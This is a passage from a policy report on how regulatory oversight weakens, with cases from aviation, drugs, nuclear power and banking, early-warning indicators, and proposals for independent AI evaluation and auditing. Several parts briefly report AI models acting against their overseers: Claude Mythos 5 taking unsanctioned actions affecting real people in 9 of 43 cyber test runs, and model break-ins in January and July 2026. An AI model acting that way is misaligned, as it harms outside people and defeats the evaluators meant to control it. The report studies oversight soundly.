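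*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) documents the pattern the model tries to explain. It studies ten financial booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the American, Irish and Spanish crises of the 2000s. In almost every one, governments loosened rules or supervision as the boom grew and tightened them after the crash. After the bubble of 1720, for example, Parliament kept in force a severe law against forming companies without its permission. It repealed that law in June 1825, at the height of another boom. A panic followed within months, and by the end of 1826 close to 10 percent of English banks had failed.

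Finance provides the best outside support for the belief that trust weakens oversight. In the General Social Survey, Americans' confidence in banks peaked around the repeal of a major banking law in the late 1990s and again near the top of the housing boom. Confidence collapsed after the crash, and Congress passed the most extensive banking reform since the 1930s.

But there are several reasons for caution. Dagher took most of the ten cases from a list of the most famous bubbles in history, so booms that ended quietly are missing. Sweden, one of the ten, relaxed its banking rules before its crisis in the 1990s, but its supervision didn't decay. In both 1720 and 1825, members of Parliament had a financial motive as well as confidence, because they held shares in the companies they were protecting. Optimism is also part of the danger in banking, because confident people borrow and lend more,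 whereas local support for a reactor doesn't itself make a meltdown more likely.

The staffing figures are also ambiguous. The number of American financial regulators fell from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, returning to its mid-1980s level. Part of that fall was reasonable, because the government had hired many of those regulators to deal with an earlier wave of bank failures. In Ireland, spending on central bank staff kept rising through the boom while the government openly adopted a "light-touch" policy, so staffing figures would not have shown the change.

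Dagher suggests that the pattern may arise because voters become optimistic or because they stop paying attention once a crisis is over, and treats the second reason as roughly a special case of the first. The difference matters for this question because voters who have only stopped paying attention might support the supervisors if a reporter or a hearing raised the subject.

Politics explains the timing of the American cuts better than anything else. The FAA lost inspectors after a change of president in 1981, and Congress closed its technology office after a change of majority in 1995. The FDA's job cuts, the weakening of the NRC and the end of the AI reporting duty all followed the change of president in 2025. Because the last three happened under one administration, the five cuts reflect only three political events. The cuts also had little to do with how the public felt about each technology.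 Oversight of nuclear power and AI loosened within months in 2025, although nuclear power was popular and AI was not.

Making regulators independent of politicians would reduce such swings. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, in *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator*, find that independence steadies policy from one election to the next but makes it more expensive to keep the industry from capturing the regulator.

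### Moving effort to where it is needed

An agency with a limited budget should spend less time on work that has turned out to be safe and more on work it doesn't yet understand, so inspecting one activity less often may be good management. If so, the agency should be able to show its evidence that the activity is safe and say where it redirected the effort.

NIH passes both tests for its laboratory rules, because it had evidence for relaxing them and its committee moved on from well-understood bacteria to gene therapy in patients. The FAA had evidence to support letting Boeing certify its own finished planes again in 2026, but it does not yet pass the test of how it uses the inspectors this freed. The FDA had good reason to speed up its reviews in 1992, but the new money did not go toward monitoring drugs once they were on the market. The FAA of the early 1980s fails both tests, and without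 records of its own findings it could not have moved its effort sensibly even if it had wanted to.

New evidence about risk explains a few of the reductions in oversight well, but it explains most of them poorly, because the people making those cuts had no such evidence and seldom claimed to have any.

### Direct evidence on trust

The cases can show whether trust came before a change, but two other kinds of evidence measure trust and checking directly. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer, 2010) compared countries and found that those where fewer people said most others could be trusted tended to have heavier regulation, such as more steps to open a business. Distrustful people also wanted more government control, even in countries where they knew the government was corrupt.

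"Regulation and Distrust" argues that the influence runs in both directions. People who expect businesses to behave badly demand rules, and heavy rules under corrupt officials give people little chance to learn to trust one another. If so, rising trust could reduce the demand for oversight, as is commonly believed. But trusting societies may also need fewer rules because people there cheat less, in which case lighter regulation would not be a sign that oversight had decayed.

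Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at individual users. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, normally asks for permission before it takes certain actions, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users.

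The increase in interruptions among experienced users doesn't quite show that experience teaches people to check better. Some of it may come from the change of method, since a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one, while a user who approves everything in advance has to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who had bad experiences may have quit before they became experienced. An interruption count doesn't show how many mistakes got through.

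Neither study can show how institutions behave. Aghion and colleagues compared the amount of regulation in different countries and did not follow any agency as trust in a technology grew. They also mainly measured trust in other people, which is different from trust in reactors or software. Programmers using Claude Code often find a mistake within minutes and have to fix it themselves, whereas an inspectorate may go decades without an accident. Someone else sets the inspectorate's budget, and the officials who cut its inspections have usually left by the time anybody is hurt.

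### Trust among officials

Judging by these cases, public trust is at most a background condition for weaker oversight. It can make it politically easier to cut oversight, as it probably did for the NRC in 2025, but budgets, changes of government and company influence explain far more.

Officials' trust in the companies they oversee may matter much more. Barkett and colleagues argue that, before the 737 MAX failures, decades of mostly successful work with Boeing had led the FAA to rely on trust instead of checking for itself. The public didn't have to share that trust, or even know about it. The same is true of the FAA officials who wanted to return Boeing's authority in August 2023 despite the trend in their own data, and of the Japanese regulator that accepted the industry's tsunami method without checking it.

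From outside, this kind of trust looks much like capture, and each can strengthen the other. But officials who honestly trust a company should change their minds when shown contrary data, whereas captured officials have reasons to ignore it. In August 2023 nobody at the FAA seems to have shown the numbers to the people making the request, so we can't tell from that case whether it was trust or capture.

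## Early-warning signs that oversight is weakening

In August 2023, the FAA officials who wanted to restore Boeing's authority had inspection data that was evidence against doing so, but apparently nobody had shown them the trend. Many overseers keep similar records, and an auditor or reporter who tracked a few of them every year might notice an agency weakening before anyone got hurt.

### Why accidents come too late

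Serious accidents are usually too rare to reveal a decline in oversight in time, as in the invented example of the inspectorate that kept cutting its visits. New inspectors can take years to become fully effective, so a warning about lost staff has to come years before the harm. A warning about a single airline can still help a week before, because the regulator can ground the airline.

Flying can also get safer while oversight gets worse, as happened in the early 1980s, because better aircraft and training can outweigh weaker inspection for years.

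### Ten signs

Each of these signs is a share, a rate or an age, because a raw total, such as the number of inspectors, can rise even when the industry is growing faster.

| Sign | How to calculate it | Where to find the data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for the workload | Qualified staff ÷ aircraft, plants or major model releases | Agency budgets, industry registers |
| Company's share of the evidence | Safety checks the company did itself ÷ all checks behind a decision | Approval files |
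| Unannounced checks | Visits without notice ÷ all visits | Inspection logs |
| Repeat findings | Faults already found at the same company in the past three years ÷ all faults found | Inspection database |
| Age of open recommendations | Median time since an outside body made each one | Auditors' and accident boards' lists |
| Overdue follow-up studies | Unfinished studies past their original deadline ÷ all unfinished studies | Approval letters |
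| Exemptions | Waivers and extensions granted ÷ those requested | Agency decisions |
| Near misses | Reports ÷ flights, patients or model runs | Incident reporting systems |
| Moves to industry | Leavers who join a company they oversaw within two years ÷ all leavers | Ethics filings |
| Staff warnings overruled | Written safety objections that managers reject or leave unanswered ÷ all objections | Internal records of dissent |

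The share of trials that are overdue depends on which approvals are counted. In 2022, 35 of the FDA's accelerated approvals had a confirmatory trial past its original completion date. That is 13 percent of all 278 approvals but 34 percent of the 104 with unfinished trials, and the larger figure is a better measure of how well the agency was following up. Delays also need to be measured against the original deadline. TEPCO moved its own deadline for rechecking whether its plants could withstand earthquakes from 2009 to 2016, so a measure based on the new date would have shown no delay.

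A low rate of reported near misses is the hardest sign to interpret, because it can mean either that the technology is operating safely or that people are not reporting problems, as happened in gene therapy trials before Jesse Gelsinger's death.

### Testing the signs on past failures

Eight of the ten signs were visible before at least one past failure. Most of them also appeared in places where no known harm followed.

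| Sign | Where it was visible | How long before | Where it appeared without known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for the workload | FAA inspector cuts, 1981–83 | 13 years before the ValuJet crash | Most other airlines in the same years |
| Company's share of the evidence | Boeing's unit held 79 of 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX | 23 months before the first crash | Most approved drugs, whose makers run their own trials |
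| Unannounced checks | No figures | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repeat findings | FAA audits of Boeing's factories, 2021–23 | Up to three years before the door plug blew out | Boric acid deposits, common at other reactors |
| Age of open recommendations | Request for fire detectors in cargo holds, 1988 | Eight years before ValuJet | FAA inspection reforms running a year or more late in 1998 |
| Overdue follow-up studies | TEPCO's earthquake recheck, due June 2009 | 21 months before Fukushima | Unknown; late drug trials leave the harm uncertain |
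| Exemptions | Extra time for Davis-Besse to inspect its reactor | A few months before workers found the hole | Laboratory bacteria exempted in 1981 |
| Near misses | Higher incident rate at new airlines, 1990–94 | At least 16 months before ValuJet | About half of those airlines, which had no incidents |
| Moves to industry | No figures | Unknown | Securities lawyers who enforced the law strictly |
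| Staff warnings overruled | Advice to consider recertifying ValuJet | Three months before the crash | Objections to the 737 MAX's rudder cables |

The best warnings named a specific danger. In 1988, the accident board asked for what ValuJet's cargo hold would lack eight years later. National staffing was a much vaguer sign. The FAA had been rebuilding its inspector force for 12 years when ValuJet crashed, but the shortage that mattered was in one Atlanta office, and a national figure would not have shown it.

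By February 1996 that office was short-staffed, ValuJet had open violations, and headquarters had advised the office to consider recertification. Any one of these signs might have been harmless, but together they were a good reason to look harder. Warnings help only if the overseer then looks in the right place, and the special inspection the office began skipped the contractor that packed the oxygen generators.

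Some failures would not have shown up in any of the ten signs. The FDA had no power to order a follow-up study of Vioxx, so none was overdue. Chubu Electric's falsified earthquake data would hardly have changed the Japanese regulator's numbers on any of the signs, and the regulator learned of the fraud from a whistleblower.

The test also makes the signs look more reliable than they are, because it starts from known failures. If managers at every agency overrule ten staff warnings a year, we learn very little from finding one such warning before a crash. A fair test would record the signs at many agencies now and compare them with what happens over the next decade. Until someone does that, a change in one of the signs is a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that oversight has failed.

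### Why counts mislead and targets fail

The FAA's inspection totals for ValuJet and Boeing did not show whether its staff had examined the dangerous parts, and counts of AI tests have the same weakness. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack. An institute could therefore learn less from 30 low-budget tests than from five higher-budget ones.

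Ratios are better, but they also fail once managers try to improve the number instead of the work it measures. An agency can reduce the age of its open recommendations by closing them early, and FAA managers wrongly declared four complete after the ValuJet crash. Inspectors can keep repeat findings low by recording each fault as isolated. A ministry can eliminate exemptions by weakening the rule until nobody needs one.

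Dave and colleagues simulated a similar problem in AI testing. Six invented developers competed for customers over 40 monthly rounds and learned which investments raised their test scores fastest. Their scores then drifted away from how well their models served customers. When the evaluator kept the test questions and their weighting secret, the gap narrowed on most tests but widened on a few. This result is partly built into the assumptions, so the simulation shows how such a gap could arise but not how large it is in practice. It also suggests that secrecy alone would not protect a measure of oversight. It would be safer for someone outside the agency to calculate the figures and check a sample of the underlying cases.

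### Telling decay from justified relaxation

When a warning sign changes, three questions help show whether the change in oversight is justified. Did the overseer publish its evidence? Did it set its criterion before it saw the results? Can it reverse the change quickly?

NIH did well on the first and third tests when it relaxed its laboratory rules publicly and in steps, but it had no numerical threshold, which left more room for argument about whether the evidence was good enough. The FAA's 2026 decision on Boeing does well only on the third, because it followed a reversible trial. The FDA's 2025 job cuts fail all three, since they came with no evidence or criterion, and new staff can't quickly replace the lost experience.

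An oversight body can reduce its activity without weakening its oversight. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three conditions it had set for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. It resumed most of its work by October 1. The pause was not a relaxation in the usual sense, since nobody had found the models to be safer, but anyone who looked only at the number of tests could have mistaken it for weakening oversight.

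The second question is harder to answer when the criterion changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. A revised threshold may well be better, but readers can tell whether the risk or the standard has changed only if the company also reports how its models score against the old one.

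An overseer can pass all three tests and still be wrong, for instance by setting a criterion that is easy to meet. The tests are most useful for finding changes that nobody has tried to justify.

### Staff and money for AI oversight in late 2026

The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff. Britain's science department, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is roughly one model a month if the count starts from the institute's opening in November 2023. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its current annual budget.

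The American center has $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress provided up to $10 million for the center's first year, so its budget has not grown with the industry. The center is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

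The American center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money. But while its reports stay secret, outsiders can't check whether political pressure has changed its findings. The American center shows more signs of weakening than the British one in staffing, activity and independence.

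Private money may soon exceed both public budgets. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI from inside the companies that build it. Each company would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, or at least 20 times the American center's budget. The partnership could add a lot of expertise, but the company under evaluation is paying for part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

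It is also unclear which activity overseers should count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three sets of rules, one since revoked, that single out powerful models by the computing used to train them. None sets a threshold for the computing a model uses after training, although developers can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in one model might require only 10²⁴ in another that does more of its computing after training. An overseer that counted only large training runs would miss the second model.

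### Access for outside testers

In September 2026 Britain's institute lost its early access to new models for 17 days because it has no legal power to demand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models until American agencies finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model to the institute.

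Even when a developer consents, testers often have only days to examine a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues found that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before a launch. Short tests can miss dangerous abilities, and they can exaggerate them because evaluators have no time to repeat a surprising result.

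The depth of testers' access to a model matters as much as the time they get with it. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only prompt a model and read its output. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, they have full access to its internals and can retrain it. Testers often get only the lowest level. Deeper access increases the risk of leaks and takes up developers' staff time, though the researchers think safeguards used in other industries could manage both problems.

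In October, METR gained employee-like access at Anthropic, which goes further than a few days of testing but covers only one company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. The British institute runs its own tests, though it needs the developer's consent to test before a release.

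### Withheld evidence and late incident reports

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed much of the evidence behind METR's November work. The increase in removals came with deeper scrutiny, so it is poor evidence that oversight is weakening.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but no published figure shows what share of the relevant evidence stays secret.

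Incident reports can arrive late. Anthropic disclosed a January 2026 break-in by one of its models about eight months later. It traced this incident and three others to tests from the same evaluation partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Detecting one incident promptly could have led staff to the others.

A count of incidents means little without a count of the chances for one to happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs, or 21 percent. Anthropic's own search of about 481 million records found four serious incidents, or about one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. The British testers had deliberately given the model internet access and used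 a version without its usual cyber safeguards, while many of the 481 million records came from work with little chance of such an incident.

Public incident totals have a similar problem. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite 149 recorded AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and consider these figures severe underestimates. AI use also grew over those years, so the totals cannot show whether AI became more dangerous per use.

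### What nobody measures

| Sign | Best available figure for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for the workload | More than 100 British technical staff; more than 30 models tested | An agreed count of major releases |
| Company's share of the evidence | None | Share of the tests behind each release that outsiders ran |
| Unannounced checks | None | Any count |
| Repeat findings | Four Anthropic incidents in tests from one partner | A record of faults by developer and cause |
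| Age of open recommendations | None | Time that evaluators' criticisms stay unresolved |
| Overdue follow-up studies | 9 percent of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for monitoring after release | Deadlines for retesting frontier models |
| Exemptions | EU's 16-month delay for most high-risk uses | Developers' waivers of their own safety rules |
| Near misses | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of one test | Incidents per million ordinary uses |
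| Moves to industry | Some senior British staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Number of public testers who leave for developers |
| Staff warnings overruled | None | Any count, inside companies or public institutes |

The two signs that gave the most specific warnings before the ValuJet crash are among the largest gaps in the published data on AI. Nobody publishes how long AI developers take to fix the faults that outside evaluators find, or how often managers overrule staff who object to a release. An AI company could therefore repeat the FAA's mistakes over the cargo hold, or over the lost advice to consider recertifying ValuJet, and no published figure would show it.

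## Standing mechanisms that keep oversight working, and their record

Aviation has a public record of unfixed faults, which AI lacks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tracks each of its recommendations until the recipient acts or refuses, even in quiet years when few people are paying attention to safety.

### Accident investigation without the power to make rules

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. It decides the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and moved it out in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies, because an accident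 may expose faults in the department's own work.

The board's lack of rule-making power is partly a strength. If it wrote aviation rules, it would have to judge its own rules after each crash. It also doesn't have to balance safety against cost, so it can describe a danger plainly and leave the FAA to explain why removing the danger would cost too much. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days.

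Recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has closed. The rate has changed little for decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5 percent for 1988 and 82.2 percent for 2008, although these look like running totals, so one bad year would barely affect them.

The rate also counts a manufacturer's rewrite of a page in a maintenance manual as much as a regulator's order for new equipment on thousands of planes. And it is an average across recipients whose records differ widely. A journalism center found that the federal railroad regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

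Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. Publicity can shorten this. Within six weeks of the January 2025 collision near Washington, the board issued two urgent recommendations about helicopter routes, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report, a year after the crash, made 50 more. In July 2026, after Congress had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill, the board's chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

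Barkett and colleagues want a similar investigator for AI that would publish its findings in full. It would need the legal power to collect logs, interview staff and preserve a copy of the model involved, since developers often replace their models within months. It would also need a definition of the incidents it must investigate, so that a company couldn't decide which ones counted.

Barkett and colleagues concede that AI failures are harder to trace than a worn rubber seal. But investigators could have learned a lot about the July 2026 break-in by examining OpenAI's security, without understanding what went on inside the model.

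### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a landing clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't regulate pilots, agreed to collect the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976, mostly with FAA money, and has received more than two million reports.

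People who send a report give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the slip with the name on it as proof that the person reported. The system is therefore confidential, although Barkett and colleagues describe it as anonymous. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

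Because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't measure how often near misses happen. Collecting reports also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. Michigan Public (2025) reports that between October 2021 and December 2024, planes and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times, or almost 13 times a day, at the Washington airport where the 2025 collision happened. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyze it well enough or act in time, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems, so it also missed warnings about its own helicopters.

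An AI version would let engineers and testers report a close call to a body that can't punish them or their employer. California's mandatory incident reports don't offer this protection, because the state that receives them can also seek penalties. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with many thousands of airline pilots, and a description of an unusual model could identify the company even without a name. The receiving body could wait to publish a problem until it had seen it at two or more companies, unless the danger was urgent.

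### Auditors that companies don't choose

The best experiment on independent auditing comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the state could close a plant that filed no audit. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

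Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they found.
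- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but ordinary audits caught only 7 percent. The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance.

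About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, or 28 percent lower according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

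Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice.

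AI has far fewer companies and auditors than Gujarat, so random assignment might mean choosing among only three or four qualified teams. But the other parts of Gujarat's system could work on a small scale. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of a model. This would catch careless or dishonest testing, but not a test that measures the wrong thing, because both teams would get the same misleading result.

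### Rotating inspectors

Even before the experiment, Gujarat barred an audit firm from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row. Many audits were false anyway, so rotation alone doesn't keep auditors honest when the company chooses and pays them. But there is evidence that inspectors become less effective the more they return to the same site.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations each. Audit teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and 8 percent fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand that bought its goods, paid for the audit. Both estimates compare audits of the same factory and account for the tendency of factories to improve from one audit to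 the next.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA investigators' inspections of medical-device plants with the plants' later product recalls. Inspection results predicted recalls well, but less reliably as the same investigator kept returning. The risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third. These results are evidence against the view that a returning auditor who reports fewer violations does so because she knows the factory well enough to avoid false alarms.

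The figure for third visits is much less certain than the one for second visits, because *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* included 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. Neither study assigned inspectors at random, so if the FDA tended to send the same investigator back to troubled plants, some of the extra recalls would have happened anyway.

Short and colleagues found that longer-serving inspection teams reported more violations, though the gain shrank over time. Training in auditing also helped, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. An overseer should therefore keep its inspectors for years but move them between sites. For AI, an evaluator could move to another developer after evaluating two major models, while a colleague stays on so that the new team doesn't start from nothing.

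### Scheduled review and sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters want to force politicians to decide whether old rules are still useful. But oversight can end because nobody managed to pass a renewal, even if hardly anyone wanted it to end.

In July 2023 the U.S. House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the federal program for protecting chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. The program expired, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants. Even a small risk of failure at each renewal adds up. If a renewal comes due every five years and has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one lapse in 20 years is 34 percent.

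A scheduled review keeps the rules in force while officials reconsider them. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1116*, American law requires the NTSB's chairman to review the board's open recommendations at least every five years and decide whether to update, close or reissue each one. The chairman must also give Congress the reasons for each decision. But legislators can ignore a review. Congress had required yearly assessments of the FAA's staffing needs since 1978, and the number of inspectors still fell in the early 1980s.

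Expiry dates are safer on exemptions than on oversight, because if Congress fails to renew an exemption, the company has to meet the ordinary rule again. AI rules will need frequent revision, since a threshold such as 10²⁶ computing operations can soon become a poor guide to danger. A yearly review could update the threshold, with the old one staying in force until a new one replaces it.

### Fees, resident inspectors and checks on the regulator

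Industry fees can protect an overseer from a legislature that wants to save money, but their terms can restrict what the overseer does with them. Drug fees, for example, could not at first be spent on post-market surveillance. Fees also don't stop political cuts, and the FDA lost staff in 2025 despite having them.

Fees are most dangerous when companies can choose which regulator to pay. American banks could do this before 2008 by changing their legal form. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory for every large developer and go into a common pool that the overseer can spend on any part of its work. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of combined revenue would raise $100 million a year,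 ten times the American AI center's budget.

Resident inspectors can watch work that a company would not schedule for a visitor, such as repairs at night. But they can get used to warning signs, as they did at Davis-Besse. The NRC limits how long a resident may stay at one plant, which helps with familiarity, but residents also need specialists they can call when they lack expertise. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic are the closest equivalent in AI, but a public inspector would have a legal right to be there.

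Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments who report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They can't order an agency to change, but they can demand its records. The Transportation Department's inspector general exposed gaps in the FAA's audits of Boeing's factories. These offices are vulnerable because a president can remove their leaders. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those for the departments that contain the FAA and the FDA, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

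A government can silence its own regulators more easily than foreign ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency organizes reviews in which foreign regulators examine a country's nuclear oversight. The reviewers can be too polite. A team that visited Japan in 2007 praised the legal framework and suggested clarifying the safety agency's role, but Japan didn't separate the agency from the industry ministry until after the Fukushima accident. Foreign regulators with their own powers have a better record. In March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. An AI institute in one country could retest models that another country's institute had cleared, but only if developers had to give it access.

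### Criteria for giving powers back

Before returning a delegated power to a company, an overseer should publish what the company has to achieve, how long the trial will last and what would make the overseer take the power back. Federal auditors asked the FAA for such criteria in Boeing's case.

A numerical criterion also helps determine how long a trial should last. If the FAA wanted 95 percent confidence that Boeing's inspectors missed a serious fault on fewer than one plane in 100, government inspectors would have to recheck 299 planes in a row without finding a missed fault. If Boeing built 42 planes a month and its own inspectors handled half of them, those rechecks would take about 14 months. An eight-month trial would cover about 168 planes and could rule out only a miss rate above about 1.8 percent.

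The FAA had other evidence about Boeing's factories, so its decision to return the authority in 2026 may still have been right. The same approach would suit an AI developer that wants permission to take over an outside evaluator's tests. Both could test the same models in parallel, and the developer would take over only if its results matched the evaluator's closely enough.

### Proposals for auditing AI

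In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for AI audits. They want private auditors to use confidential information to verify companies' safety claims. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its released models, so audits would cover internal agents like those behind the July break-in.

The plan has four levels of assurance. Level 1 would apply to all frontier developers and matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what a company tells them. Level 2 would soon apply to the most advanced developers and requires more access to confidential material and less reliance on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible. An auditor at Level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company.

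Audit findings would also be conditional and would expire when a key condition no longer held, for example after a developer changed a model's safeguards. An expired finding would no longer offer reassurance, but oversight would continue.

Brundage and colleagues propose that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the nonprofit board that has overseen American accounting firms since 2002. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. But Duflo and colleagues point out that the 2002 reform didn't fundamentally change accounting firms' incentives, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

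The AI plan calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but doesn't make a common pool a condition of starting. The Gujarat results suggest that the pool should be set up early. Several of the plan's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain business from the plan, which is a reason to examine its payment rules closely. Dave and colleagues note that other evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own independence, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

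Rules could also tighten automatically as models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues tie the strictness of an audit partly to how close a company is to the leaders, and count a model as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best. Under such a rule, a model could need a deep audit when it led the field and a lighter one a year later, even though it was no less dangerous. The lighter audit might be reasonable if people had built defenses in the meantime, but somebody would have to check that they had. A rule tied to what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, wouldn't loosen just because other models had improved.

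Barkett and colleagues would require new evidence of safety before each wider stage of a model's release. They would also give people who don't answer to the managers shipping the product the power to stop the release. By contrast, engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch were expected to prove that it was unsafe.

### Cost, secrecy, expertise and incumbents

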